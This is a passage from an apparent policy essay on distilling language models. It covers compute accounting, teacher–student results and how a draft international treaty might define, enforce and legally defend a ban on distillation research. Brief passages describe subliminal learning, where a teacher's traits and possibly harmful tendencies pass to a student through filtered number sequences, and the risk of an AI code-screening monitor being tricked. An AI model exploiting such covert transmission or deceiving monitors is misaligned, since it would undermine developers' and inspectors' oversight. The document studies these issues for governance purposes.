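Distillation did cut the compute needed 50-fold when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been trained with GRPO. The student reached its teacher's 33.9% on competition math after 0.2 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with 10.1 × 10^18 for GRPO. But the developer has to run GRPO first to create this teacher, so the total is 10.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the distilled student is only about as good as the teacher the developer already had.

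It is not clear why the Qwen team saw the opposite with outside teachers. Its student had already learned from teachers' answers, which may have made the teachers' scores more useful. But Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuned students, including one whose teacher had written its fine-tuning data, and GRPO still did better. Their runs were probably far smaller than Qwen's, and either team may have tuned one method better than the other. Answer length could also explain part of the difference. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a hybrid of the two methods taught a student to write shorter answers, and each training step soon took less time than under reinforcement learning, even though the hybrid also had to run a teacher.

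### The cost of the teacher

Developers who distill a model they did not have to train get the benefit of someone else's spending. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out how much this matters. The team, mostly at Apple, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using logit matching in place of ordinary pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%:

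L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on ordinary text. L̃ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training, N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are positive constants estimated from the experiments. The teacher's size and training data do not appear because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

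The cost has three parts, here with S for student and T for teacher:

total FLOP ≈ 6N_S D_S (training the student) + 2N_T D_S (running the teacher) + 6N_T D_T (training the teacher)

Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 0.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Running a teacher with 8 billion parameters on those tokens takes 1.6 × 10^21, and training that teacher on 160 billion tokens takes 7.7 × 10^21. A developer that already has the teacher needs 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a quarter of the total, and one that can reuse the teacher's stored probabilities needs about 6%.

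Busbridge and colleagues found that when all three parts count toward the compute and the teacher serves only one student, ordinary training always produces a better model than distillation does with the same compute. Distillation does better only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, after which ordinary training catches up. That amount is higher for larger students.

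These results concern pretraining on English web text, and the formula predicts loss rather than test scores, so the results may not hold for the reasoning models that governments worry about.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A better teacher improves the student only up to a point. In the formula above, a better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, because it is harder for the student to imitate, and eventually the second effect is larger. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well the teacher and student learn, which is only partly determined by their size.

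Liu and colleagues saw a milder version after pretraining. They trained base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO, then used each to teach the same 4-billion-parameter student. The larger teachers were better at math, but the student scored 35.8% with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.5% with the 8-billion and 33.0% with the 14-billion. Other pairings failed outright. One student fell to 6.6%, below its starting score, when taught by an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that had received further GRPO training. Another ended at 0% in math, coding, general knowledge and following instructions, although its teacher was the strongest model overall.

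A teacher's score is therefore a poor measure of its value as a teacher. Zhan and colleagues showed this by retraining teachers to be easier or harder to learn from. Students of the easier teachers outperformed students trained by standard methods. The harder teachers maintained their own performance on the tasks, but their students' performance collapsed.

This weakens the assumption that students would keep getting the same share of a teacher's ability even if distillation methods stopped improving. If frontier models keep improving and small students do not, the gap between them may widen, and closing it would take new methods or larger students.

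### What is known about data

Data is the hardest of the three contributions to separate, because in fine-tuning the teacher generates it and developers then choose what to keep. The Qwen team used an older model's answers to start training its flagship models, but first removed answers with wrong results, heavy repetition or signs of guesswork. Research on such filtering is arguably research on distillation, and the drafters of a restriction would have to specify whether it counts.

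More data helps, but with diminishing returns. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, distillation outperformed ordinary training when training tokens were limited, but lost this advantage when they were plentiful.

The choice of training problems can matter little in distillation. Liu and colleagues divided a math dataset into eight groups by how often the student and teacher solved each problem, and trained separate students on each group. On competitions outside the dataset, the distilled students all scored between 15% and 18%, while the GRPO students ranged from 11.9% to 20.5%. Part of what a student learns from an outside teacher therefore seems not to depend on which problems it trains on.

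### Holding the teacher fixed

The most direct evidence on methods comes from experiments that change only the method. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared two methods using the same 8-billion-parameter teacher and 2-billion-parameter student, both able to handle images and text. The student's average test score was 52.9 before training. Standard on-policy distillation raised it to 53.5 in 132 GPU-hours, and the refined method raised it to 57.0 in 60 GPU-hours. The refinement therefore accounted for 3.5 of the 4.1 points gained, although its developers also chose the tests.

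Most refinements may do worse than that. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared ten forms of self-distillation with plain GRPO for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Each method had twelve runs across four benchmarks. GRPO averaged 49.7. Eight of the ten scored lower, the worst at 39.5, and the other two scored 51.3 and 54.3. The best method used 16% more GPU-hours than GRPO, and the best of ten methods will tend to score well partly by luck.

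One distillation method saves compute even when training the teachers is counted. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist in math and another in coding by GRPO, then distilled both into a single student, with each specialist scoring the problems in its own subject. Training the specialists took 10.7 × 10^18 FLOP, and the distillation took another 0.55 × 10^18. The whole process used 42% less compute than GRPO needed to reach the same results on both subjects together. With four subjects, the saving was 32%. This is consistent with the finding that training a teacher for one student takes more compute than it saves, because here no single teacher could do what the student does. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both use this method, which requires no outside model.

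The comparisons differ in what they can isolate:

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled and undistilled 32B models (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Base model | Access to a teacher, and method | Neither |
| Distillation and reinforcement learning (*Qwen3 Technical Report*) | Starting model | Access to a teacher, and method | Neither |
| Students of weaker and stronger teachers (Busbridge and colleagues) | Student, tokens, method | Teacher | Teacher quality |
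| Students trained on eight groups of problems (Liu and colleagues) | Student, teachers, method | Problems | Choice of data |
| Standard and refined distillation (*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation*) | Student, teacher | Method | Method |
| Ten forms of self-distillation (*More Methods, Better Agents?*) | Benchmarks, number of runs | Method | Method |

### If method research stopped today

If the worry is that capabilities will spread, there is a strong case that a research ban would come too late. Fine-tuning was enough to bring a 32-billion-parameter model close to R1. Logit matching, on-policy distillation and the recipe for merging specialists are already published, and the Qwen team gained 19 points on AIME from on-policy distillation using a method published in 2023. Teachers would keep improving even if a ban froze methods, so a student fine-tuned on next year's best model would usually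 have better answers to learn from. The poor record of recent refinements also suggests that losing a year of research might set distillation back less than the number of papers implies.

The opposing case is that small gains compound. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of training compute by 2.8 each year, close to the factor of three that Scher and colleagues cite. Cheaper hardware multiplies this by another 1.4, so a fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this growth will let developers with small budgets approach the performance of the largest ones, because each further increase in compute brings less improvement. They are unsure whether this holds for models trained on synthetic data, which includes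 a teacher's output.

They give no figure for distillation's share of the 2.8, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Growth by a factor of 2.8 a year compounds to a factor of 22 over three years. If distillation research supplied a tenth of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, freezing the research would reduce the total to 16. If it supplied half, the total would fall to less than 5. The lower share seems more plausible for pretraining, where much progress comes from better model designs and data. The share could be much higher in post-training, where developers now use distillation to combine specialist models.

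This uncertainty matters most for a compute cap, because the cap would have to hold for many years and even a modest yearly gain would add up.

A fairly simple experiment would narrow the range of estimates. Researchers could train the same student with each combination of an old or new teacher and an old or new method, keeping total compute equal. If the old method did nearly as well as the new one with both teachers, freezing research would limit student performance only slightly. If the old method fell further behind with the stronger new teacher, a freeze would limit performance more as frontier models improved.

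## Writing a rule against distillation research

A government that wanted to halt research on distillation methods would have to define that research and decide which activities to forbid. The most detailed text it could work from is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Article VIII restricts some AI research and leaves the details to an international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The word "distillation" does not appear in the treaty's fifteen articles, their notes or the appendices, so anyone applying the treaty to a distillation paper would have to argue from its general wording. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) studies how inspectors could check compliance with such restrictions but leaves open which research the restrictions should cover.

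### Which activities to forbid

Article VIII divides restricted research into two classes. Governments must monitor Controlled Research and open it to review by the agency. They must not conduct Banned Research and must stop everyone in their jurisdiction from conducting it. Paragraph 4 also forbids them to assist, encourage or share Banned Research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made the list long to cover projects that cross borders, such as a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third.

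Only a ban on conducting research would affect work that a company doesn't publish. The ban would also have to cover very small projects. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that the draft treaty uses as its unit of computing capacity, and eight of them cost roughly $250,000 in 2025.

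A ban on publishing is easier to apply because anyone can see a publication, and Scher and colleagues suggest that countries start by restricting publishing and funding. Such a ban would limit the spread of capabilities more than their growth. Developers who learn new methods from papers would fall behind, but a company that invented a method could still use it in secret and might benefit from its rivals not knowing about it.

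Secrecy rules have American precedents, but these leave a constitutional question open. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the act violates freedom of speech. Until 1996, arms export rules restricted the spread of cryptography. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors from disclosing or even using their inventions, and agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents. Scher and colleagues cite precedents like these as evidence that a rule is feasible, but acknowledge that the precedents do not prove it would work.

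Paragraph 4 does not mention code. Releasing code would probably count as publishing or sharing, but a drafter should mention it explicitly, since working code can be more useful than the paper that describes it. Ordinary training software already contains most of what distillation needs, so its maintainers would have to know which updates they could still release.

A ban on funding distillation research would mainly affect universities, because companies pay for their own. It would probably shift the work toward the organizations least likely to publish it.

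Writing a rule for teaching is harder. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information, whereas Article VIII classifies research activities and sets no cutoff date. A lecturer who explains a distillation method from 2023 could argue that this is not research, and a strict regulator could reply that she is teaching Banned Research. Exempting methods published before a set date would resolve this, and it would do little harm because anyone can already read about them.

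Paragraph 4 also has a gap, because it restricts only what governments themselves do. The duty to stop private companies and citizens comes from paragraph 3, which covers only conducting research. On a literal reading, a government could therefore let a private university teach Banned Research. The treaty's notes and the *Summary* of the treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) both assume that governments must prevent all the listed activities. A drafter who agrees should write that duty into the article.

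### How the draft treaty would class distillation research

An earlier version of the treaty would have covered distillation research with little room for dispute. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, restricts improvements to "methods used to create frontier models" that would increase capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It defines those methods to include data generation, data curation, training algorithms and post-training. Collecting a teacher model's answers is data generation, and on-policy distillation is a training algorithm.

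The November 2025 version keeps this definition in Article II but no longer uses it in Article VIII. That article now covers improvements in training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. It also covers training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds" in the treaty.

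Most distillation research does not clearly fit any of these descriptions. A student usually ends up less capable than its teacher, so ordinary distillation does not bring superintelligence closer, although merging several specialists into one model might. It is also unclear how large a saving is "dramatic", because the article gives no number. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, merging two specialists used 42% less compute than reinforcement learning, a reduction by a factor of 1.7, compared with 7.2 for the transformer.

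The wording about evading thresholds most plausibly covers distillation. Better distillation would let a developer get more from a teacher model trained before the treaty while staying under the treaty's compute cap. But "specifically optimized" suggests an intention to evade, and most researchers want cheaper models for ordinary reasons.

The notes on Article VIII are much broader than its text. According to them, the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. They include algorithms for running a finished model, though the article covers only training. The agency could restrict nearly every paper on distillation if it followed the notes, but probably only the few with large measured gains if it followed the text.

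The agency would also decide whether restricted distillation research was Controlled or Banned, and the treaty gives it no criterion for deciding. Paragraph 4 applies only to Banned Research, so researchers could still publish and teach Controlled Research unless the agency added conditions, such as review before publication.

The head of the agency could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency. After thirty days, the change would need approval from the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, and either could veto it. The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear. Article VIII refers to Article III for the procedure, but Article III does not list Article VIII among the articles whose definitions the agency may propose to change. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft did list it, so the omission may be a mistake.

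#### The technique whitelist

Article IV adds a control that the earlier draft lacked. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the agency, and American and Chinese inspectors must check the code before a run starts. Scher and colleagues propose no entries for the list.

Each entry would need to specify where the training signal comes from. Otherwise, an entry for ordinary fine-tuning would also allow fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers, and an entry for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a reference model could allow on-policy distillation.

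The whitelist would rarely affect research directly, because most experiments are too small. The largest distillation run by Liu and colleagues, described above, used less than 1% of the 10^22 FLOP threshold. Even DeepSeek's fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers may have fallen below it. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three passes through 800,000 samples would reach 10^22 FLOP only if the samples averaged about 21,700 tokens.

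The whitelist therefore limits the use of new methods in larger training runs. Scher and colleagues also see it as a source of evidence, since an unfamiliar method in training code would suggest that someone had done restricted research.

### Four definitions and five papers

A drafter who wanted to cover distillation explicitly could define the research by the name of the technique, by its effect on the compute needed, by the researcher's purpose, or by a whitelist that forbids research on any method not listed. Five kinds of paper show how these definitions differ:

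- **Compression for phones.** Researchers distill a general chatbot into a model small enough to run on a phone.
- **A new on-policy loss.** Researchers change the formula for scoring a student's answers and test it on small models, as in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation*.
- **A statistics result.** A mathematician proves how many samples it takes to estimate a KL divergence and never mentions language models.
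- **A defense against copying.** Researchers rewrite a model's reasoning so that students learn less from it, as Ma and colleagues did.
- **A safety study.** Researchers use distillation to learn how one model can pass on unwanted behavior to another.

The best-known example of such a safety study is *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterward, although nothing in the numbers referred to owls. Harmful tendencies could pass to a student in the same way. The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. The study shows that developers cannot rely on filtering a teacher's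 output to keep the teacher's faults out of the student.

Someone trying to stop capabilities from growing would want to restrict the new loss function, but not the statistics result, the defense or the safety study. Whether to restrict phone compression is a matter of judgment, because it creates no new ability but lets people run an existing one on devices that nobody monitors.

| Would the definition cover it? | Named technique | Effect on compute | Purpose | Whitelist |
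|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression for phones | Yes | Only if the measure includes the cost of running the model | Depends on how the rule words the purpose | Only if the method is new |
| New on-policy loss | Yes, unless the authors call it something else | Only if the gain is large enough | Yes, if the authors are candid | Yes |
| Statistics result | No | Probably not | No | Only if the list governs theory as well as training |
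| Defense against copying | Yes | Usually not | No | Only if it involves a new training method |
| Safety study | Yes | No | No | No, if it uses ordinary fine-tuning |

#### By named technique

A rule might forbid "research on knowledge distillation, including logit matching, on-policy distillation and self-distillation." Researchers could easily understand this rule. It would resemble the guidelines biologists adopted at the 1975 Asilomar conference, which prohibited certain especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

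But a biologist cannot make a pathogen harmless by renaming it, while researchers can often truthfully describe a new distillation loss as reinforcement learning. A rule based on names would therefore miss some of the research it was meant to restrict. It would also cover the defense paper and the safety study, which have to distill a model to produce their results. Of the four definitions, this one fits the five papers worst.

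#### By effect on compute

Article VIII mostly defines research by its effect. A more precise version could use a ratio:

G = FLOP needed to reach a given score with the best existing method / FLOP needed with the new method

The rule might restrict any research with a G of 2 or more, whatever the method is called. The safety study would then clearly be exempt.

G depends on what the measure includes. When Liu and colleagues used a copy of the student already trained with reinforcement learning as the teacher, G was about 50. If the measure includes making that teacher, G falls to 0.98, which means the method saves nothing. The rule would have to state whether making the teacher counts.

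G can also change with scale. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important past innovations depended on the size of the training run. Judging a method by a small experiment might therefore misclassify it.

*Article VIII* also has a timing problem. It restricts improvements that "would" have a large effect, but researchers often cannot know the effect until they have run the experiment, and by then the method exists. A lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, makes a similar objection to bans that define forbidden AI by whether it could cause human extinction. Because regulation has to act before the harm, the essay recommends clear thresholds and bans on concrete precursors, as in nuclear treaties. The problem is milder here because a new training method is not itself a catastrophe, but a rule that applies only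 after a discovery can at best keep the method from spreading.

A threshold for each paper would also miss gradual progress. None of ten successive 11% cuts in the compute needed would seem dramatic, but together they would reduce it by a factor of 3.2, slightly more than the yearly progress that worries Scher and colleagues.

#### By purpose

A rule could restrict research "undertaken to improve the transfer of general abilities from one model to another." In theory, this wording gives the best results, because it covers the new loss and exempts the statistics result, the defense and the safety study. It would also cover phone compression, unless the drafter limited it to abilities beyond those of existing models.

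A rule based on the purpose of research is weak because researchers describe their own purposes. Someone who wanted to publish a new loss function could present it as a way to reduce electricity use or to study how models learn, and either might be true. A method also works equally well whatever its inventor intended. Purpose is therefore a poor basis for deciding which methods are too dangerous to develop, though it may be useful for deciding how severely to punish someone.

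The exemption in Article VIII has this problem. It covers research that is "focused on specific applications", such as medical diagnosis, and does not advance general abilities. A researcher could test a general distillation method only on medical questions and claim the exemption. The agency would then have to judge whether the method would work on other subjects, which raises the same difficulties as a rule based on effect.

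#### By whitelist

A whitelist would prohibit research unless it is approved, whereas research is usually allowed unless a rule prohibits it. The regulator would not need to predict which new methods will matter, and an author would gain nothing by renaming a method. The Atomic Energy Act similarly makes nuclear weapons information secret until an official releases it. One of Scher's examples partly follows this approach. In it, an automated reviewer flags code as restricted research because it contains a novel training algorithm, regardless of what the algorithm achieves.

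A whitelist would cover the new loss function and exempt the safety study, because Cloud and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning. How it treated the other papers would depend on its scope. The statistician would need permission to publish a theorem if the whitelist governed all research on the mathematics of training, but not if it governed only methods that someone uses to train a model.

Even a new method for a harmless purpose would need approval, so phone makers and their suppliers might have to wait for the agency before making minor changes. Such a rule would suit someone who wanted AI development to stop, but it would be far too restrictive for someone who only wanted to limit copying.

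#### A combined clause

A drafter could get closer by defining the operation in general terms and using a dated list to decide what is new:

> No person may develop or test a new method of training a general-purpose model on the outputs, probabilities or judgments of another model or another version of the same model. A method is new if it is not on the agency's list of methods published before [date]. This rule does not apply to research that trains no model.

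The clause covers the new loss even if the researchers call it reinforcement learning. The statistician trains no model, and the safety study uses a listed method, so both are exempt. A defense that rewrites the teacher's output is exempt too if the researchers test it with ordinary fine-tuning. Compressing a model for a phone is exempt unless it needs a new method.

Deciding when a change makes a method new would be the hard part. Small changes can matter as much as new formulas, as He and colleagues found when a very low cap reversed the effect of self-distillation. The list would therefore need permitted ranges for important settings, and the agency would need staff who could identify those settings.

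### The case for restricting research, and the objections

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly because better algorithms weaken limits on compute. They cite a threefold improvement in algorithms each year, which means the size threshold for monitoring chip clusters must fall to a third of its previous level each year. The treaty starts by monitoring clusters of more than 16 H100s, but after three years the equivalent threshold would be 0.6 of one H100. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also expect that algorithms can still improve a lot, because today's models need far more data than people do to learn.

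They also worry that researchers might find a different approach to AI that needs much less compute. Distillation is part of the current approach, so this worry is not a reason to restrict it.

The argument about compute limits supports restricting training research in general much more strongly than restricting distillation research alone. If a treaty restricted only distillation research, better model designs and data would continue to reduce the compute needed for training.

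#### Dual use

Research that helps people copy models often helps others prevent copying or make models safer. For example, the retraining that Zhan and colleagues used on teachers can help or hinder copying. Findings about subliminal learning help developers avoid passing on faults, but they might also help someone choose a student that will absorb more from a given teacher. A ban would therefore prevent some safety research. This is an especially serious objection to this treaty, because Scher and colleagues want it to allow more time for that research.

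The treaty's best answer to this objection is the Controlled class, which would let such studies continue under supervision. But Article VIII does not exempt safety research by name or guarantee that it would be placed in that class. The treaty mentions exceptions for safety evaluations only in Article IV, where they apply to the limits on training runs. An explicit right to conduct safety research under review would answer much of the objection, if reviews were quick enough for small research groups to bother applying.

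#### Relabeling

A strong objection to a rule that lists techniques is that researchers could continue the same work under another name, such as reinforcement learning. The objection has little force against the If Anyone Builds It draft, which restricts improvements to training algorithms of every kind and names reinforcement learning as an example. But that draft therefore restricts nearly all research on training. A narrower rule would need something like the combined clause above, and people would still dispute whether a program that grades a student model's work counts as another model.

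#### Methods already public

A research restriction cannot take back published methods. Its supporters can reply that they want to prevent future improvements.

Scher and colleagues also accept that some progress would continue despite the ban. Their proposed agency would test newly trained models to measure how much ability developers could get from a given amount of compute, and it could lower the compute thresholds in response. A law that restricted only distillation research would have no threshold to lower, so it could not offset improvements that occurred despite the restriction.

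## Enforcing a rule against distillation research

Someone enforcing a ban on distillation research could find most published work but little private work. Inspectors would normally check compliance with a research ban by monitoring the people, chips and large training runs that the research needs, but distillation research can be done with few of these. In the United States, a ban on publishing would be the easiest part of the rule to enforce but the most likely to fail in court.

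### Tracking people

Scher and colleagues describe most of their checks in Article IX of the draft treaty. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, explains what is forbidden, punishes violations and runs a secure channel for reporting restricted discoveries made by accident. The treaty's international agency could also interview researchers, monitor where they work and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which began in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

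The plan depends on there being few people to track. Scher and colleagues give estimates for several groups:

| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Probably hundreds | Common belief in the field; the head of one Amazon lab would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge training budget |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models add up to 2,708, and some companies publish no list |
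| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI platforms, students of online courses and software developers |

The figure of 5,000 is probably too low for distillation because it covers only people who build frontier models. A distillation researcher can work with a student model of a few billion parameters and a teacher model that someone else trained. The Shanghai academics who distilled o1 did not work for a leading AI company. The 70,000 conference attendees are a better starting point, although many work on unrelated topics and some capable engineers never attend.

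Interviews and employment records would do little to identify distillation researchers. A researcher who had invented a new distillation loss could truthfully tell an interviewer that she works on reinforcement learning. Her employment record would show only that she works for a company that trains models, as thousands of other people do.

Auditors inside a company would learn more than outsiders, because they could read code and experiment logs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But AI companies routinely use distillation in post-training, so an auditor would have to distinguish engineers who apply an approved method from those who improve it. Before a large run, engineers often try several settings and keep the best, which is both routine engineering and small-scale research. A list of approved methods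 with permitted ranges for each setting would make the auditor's job easier.

Scher suggests that an AI system screen all code at high-risk organizations and report only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would still need proof that each organization had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing would work better against a large company than against two people with a few chips, because the only possible informants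 would be those two people.

The threat of punishment might achieve more than inspection. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A ban on distillation research alone could work better, because researchers would have plenty of lawful work to switch to, or worse, because they could easily relabel their old work.

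### Experiments on a few chips

Researchers need computing power to test a new training method, so inspectors might try to find them through their chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates from the original papers how much compute and hardware each took. Eight H100s were enough for about half of them, which is the estimate Scher cites. Limiting researchers to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have ruled out only about half.

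The study leaves out post-training, which includes most distillation research. Barnett thinks post-training innovations may take less compute to develop, and the published distillation experiments are indeed small. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, eight H100s could repeat the largest distillation run by Liu and colleagues in about a day. The draft treaty would leave twice that many chips unmonitored, so the researchers would not have to hide theirs.

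Two facts make hardware monitoring look more promising. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, which leaves out the failed attempts behind each innovation. The hardware used to develop new innovations has also roughly doubled each year. If that growth continued, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cluster of that size would be much harder to hide. But researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. It is also unclear whether a trend in pretraining would hold for distillation.

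Monitoring works better when researchers have to test a method at scale. According to Scher, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to improve a frontier model eventually needs a large cluster. Inspectors there could check the training code for methods not on the treaty's whitelist. Scher considers this check especially valuable because a secret group could invent a method on hidden chips but could not use it on the largest clusters.

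This check is much weaker for distillation, because a training run too small for the treaty to monitor may still produce a useful student. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways developers could get comparable capabilities while staying below a regulatory threshold. Someone who secretly invented a better distillation method could therefore use it secretly too, if the student and its training data were small enough.

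The method is also easy to hide. A new loss function might take only a few lines of code, which a researcher could memorize and retype on another machine.

### When AI systems do the research

Tracking researchers makes sense only while research depends on people. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes POISE, a system in which language models search for better training algorithms. Starting from GRPO, POISE tested 64 candidates and found changes that substantially improved math results. It searches over designs of the loss, and many distillation methods also differ in their loss. Since GRPO and on-policy distillation can run on nearly the same code, a similar search could probably find new distillation methods.

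*Athanor* (October 2026) describes AI agents that carry out a whole campaign of post-training research. People built the campaign's benchmarks, training data and research environment, but its developers argue that agents could take over each of these tasks.

Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect. One person with such a system might do the work of a team, so the number of trained researchers would no longer limit how many projects an inspector had to find. A secret project now needs experts and chips, but it might then need only chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early draft of the treaty, Scher (2025) called checking a research ban one of the plan's weak points even before these systems appeared.

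Inspectors could respond by monitoring AI models. Companies that run closed models already scan requests for some prohibited uses and could add AI research to the list. Closely monitoring machines would also raise fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring researchers. Automated research may also leave better evidence. *Athanor* keeps the answer to every test item and the ancestry of every model, and links each decision to the information the agent had at the time. An inspector who could read such a record would see when an agent first tried a new distillation loss, and why.

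None of this would help if someone ran an open-weight model on private chips and deleted the records. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so Scher thinks inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

Faster research would also make the treaty's hardware limits obsolete sooner. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of up to 60 each year, while Scher and colleagues cite a factor of three. At the higher rate, the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to about a quarter of one chip within a year.

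### What American law allows

Even if inspectors could find the research, a government would need the legal power to stop it. In the United States, the main obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights, because people write, read and discuss algorithms. They expect it to protect academic research most clearly and commercial research perhaps less.

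If the government classified AI research and enforced the classification, it would impose a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

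#### Nuclear secrets

The government did persuade a judge in its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, over Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. He reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that led to nuclear war. He accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches. The Atomic Energy Act also mattered because it specifically prohibited disclosing this kind of information.

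The government won only briefly. According to Mark and Scher, it dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter that disclosed sources on the bomb's development. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine printed the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information. But the precedent is weak, since other courts may consider the opinion but are free to disagree with it.

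The government would find it harder to block a distillation paper. The main methods are already public, and the government would struggle to show that one better loss function would cause immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, but has nothing comparable for AI.

In one respect, though, secrecy would matter more for distillation. A country that learns how to build a hydrogen bomb still needs a large industry to make one, whereas someone who already has a teacher model and a few chips could use a better distillation method the day they learned it.

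#### Encryption code

Encryption is a closer comparison, because it is software that runs on ordinary computers. As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that took up less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license to publish the program, and at first said the same about his paper describing it. President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, but Bernstein still needed a license for the code.

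In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The export rules let officials delay a license indefinitely, without clear criteria or court review. Fletcher called the ruling narrow and added that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

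This ruling did not last either. Less than five months later, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The ruling therefore binds no court, although people still cite it to argue that code is speech.

Judge Fletcher's reasoning in the Bernstein encryption case would probably help a distillation researcher even more than it helped Bernstein. Finished encryption code can encrypt data as soon as a computer compiles and runs it, whereas a new loss function is an equation, and the code for it can't distill anything until someone adds a teacher model, a student model and chips.

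A government could improve its chances in court by requiring a license to publish and including the safeguards that Fletcher found missing. Under those safeguards, officials would have to decide within a short fixed time, courts would have to review refusals quickly, and the government would have to prove its case. Article VIII of the draft treaty contains none of them, so an American law implementing it would have to add them. An outright ban on publishing would still face the much stricter test from the Pentagon Papers case.

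#### Export controls

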